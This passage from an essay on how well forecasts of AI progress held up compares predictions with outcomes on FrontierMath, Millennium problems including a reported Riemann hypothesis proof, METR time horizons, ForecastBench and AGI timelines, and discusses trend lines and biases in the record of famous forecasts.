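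According to Todd, AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis

Todd had also predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, rose even faster. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, compared with about 5% for the best model in July 2025. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about 770-fold in 14 months. LEAP's experts had been far more cautious than Todd, and only 23% of them expected AI to solve FrontierMath by 2030, according to Aigazine, a news site.

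A trend line might have done better, depending on its starting point. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have extended the growth in the odds of a correct answer. FrontierMath scores had risen from 2% to 40.7% in a year, which multiplied the odds by 34. Nine more months at that rate would give 90%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% in December 2024, only weeks after the 2% result. Starting from 24%, the odds had only doubled during 2025, and the same method gives 55%. The benchmark was too new for a forecaster to tell from past scores which starting point was right.

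Todd admitted a simpler mistake. He had not fully appreciated that when underlying progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success. Someone who reads the first as a gain of two percentage points will greatly underestimate the next gain.

Forecasts about famous unsolved problems missed by much more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve such a problem or give substantial help (*Wave 2*, 2025). Aigazine reports that they gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's estimate was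 7% by December 2027. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026.

The event doesn't refute the experts' 20% forecast, but its early date makes the result more surprising. If that 20% was spread evenly over the period to the end of 2030, the experts gave the event only about a 4% chance of happening in the first year, as it did.

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is an 1859 conjecture with important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.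 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Nobody can fit a trend to a single theorem, which is either proved or not. But there had been strong signs that the forecast date was too late. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the proof a huge surprise even after that release. The evening before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He recalls replying that one could no longer be sure of such things (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

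Todd gave two reasons for his own 7%. He had expected FrontierMath to take longer to saturate, and had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. A better trend line might have corrected the first mistake, but the second was about what a high score would mean for research.

### Did a plain trend line do better than people?

Across all 38 questions settled so far in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the trend rule. The questions cover climate, nuclear weapons and biology as well as AI, and both rules did well partly because many of the quantities change slowly. The result is therefore better evidence for trend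 forecasts in general than for trend forecasts of AI.

The participants also had trouble forecasting the inputs to AI progress. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the participants' forecasts for the price of computing and the cost of the largest training runs with those from a model that Cotra built in 2020, partly from past trends. By 2023, new data already showed that some of the tournament's forecasts were inaccurate, even though they came two years after Cotra's and were for an earlier date.

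For the time horizon, we can calculate what a simple trend line would have predicted on the day of each forecast. The table uses METR's doubling times for models since 2019 and since 2024. METR calculated these for the 50% horizon, so using them for the 80% horizon is an approximation.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | People's median | Line since 2019 | Line since 2024 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
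| 50% horizon (Cotra, January) | 24 hours | 20 hours | 62 hours | about 40 hours in November |
| 80% horizon (LEAP experts, April) | 3.4 hours | 3.7 hours | 10.9 hours | 3.1 hours in May, about 6 expected by December |

Both forecasts were close to the long-run trend line, which rose too slowly. The steeper line has so far risen too fast. The geometric mean of the two lines gives 35 hours and 6.3 hours, close to the actual result in both rows. But the rows describe largely the same models and tasks, so this counts as only one success, and it was identified after the results were known.

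Todd described the same difficulty. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the slower and faster trends. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts became more accurate once he stopped averaging the two. Among people who follow AI closely, choosing too slow a trend line seems to have been the more common error. Distrust of trend lines themselves explains some of the Cybench forecasts and perhaps the superforecasters' very low probabilities in 2022.

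In one case, extending a trend line clearly beat a well-known forecaster's prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extended the scores on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability, had long predicted 2026 or 2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on the test. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that the forecasting site Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots. Either way, the trend line was much closer than Silver's prediction,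 though no better than Cowen's.

### Surveys, markets and models

These forecasts are about particular scores and events. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, are harder to check because the outcome is not yet known. RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared the main methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

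Expert surveys give the latest dates, and their results depend heavily on wording. In the largest recent survey covered by the review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Deployment time can hardly explain a 69-year gap if machines are better and cheaper at everything. Framing alone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The answers are also unstable, since the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey from one year before.

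Prediction markets and compute-based models forecast AGI in the 2030s. Markets can react to news within hours, but there are no past results to show whether their prices for distant events are reliable. Compute models have explicit assumptions that critics can test, but they still need an estimate of how much compute AGI requires. Trend extrapolation doesn't need that estimate, but it forecasts something else, such as a time horizon, which someone must then connect to AGI.

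Forecasts from all these methods have shifted towards earlier dates, which in RAND's view is a stronger signal than a shift in any one method. That is reasonable, but the methods are not very independent, because market traders read the surveys and the models, and the same new AI systems influence all the forecasts. According to RAND's review, compute trends, investment and scaling laws are the inputs with real predictive value, and too few forecasts have been settled to show which methods deserve trust.

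It advises preparing for several scenarios and deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. One suggested trigger is AI that can, without help, complete software projects lasting several weeks. By March 2026, Cotra was already citing agents that had written a C compiler from a very precise specification, a task that would take a person many weeks. Whether that counts depends on how precise the instructions are allowed to be, so a planner needs to settle this beforehand.

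### Which forecasts people remember

The public record of forecasts is not a fair sample. Bold claims attract attention because they are unlikely, so a list of famous predictions will contain many that were too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, a prediction of a gold medal in mathematics. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90% of code by 2025. By contrast, the annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

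Retrospectives can have the opposite bias. After a year of rapid progress, people who underestimated it have more reason to write than people whose forecasts were about right, because a miss makes a more interesting story. Todd and Cotra both published their misses, which is useful, but nobody knows how many others made similar forecasts and didn't write about them.

A forecast's score also depends on when it is graded. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do* (2026) called this his clearest miss, since the best figure then was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. A later review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), instead chose as his clearest miss the prediction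 that freely available models would fall behind. It also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

The record of long-range forecasts is also biased, because forecasts that were too slow can be settled sooner than those that were too fast. If someone forecasts a proof for 2035 and it arrives in 2026, the forecast is known to be too slow in 2026. If the proof won't arrive until 2045, nobody can show that the forecast was too fast until 2035 has passed. Most long-range forecasts settled so far were therefore too slow, including the dates for the Riemann hypothesis and the Millennium problems.

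Questions with a fixed closing date avoid this problem, because overestimates and underestimates become known on the same day. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, three of the seven medians in the table were too low, two were too high and two were almost exactly right. This record is more balanced than the famous misses in mathematics suggest, though the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI.
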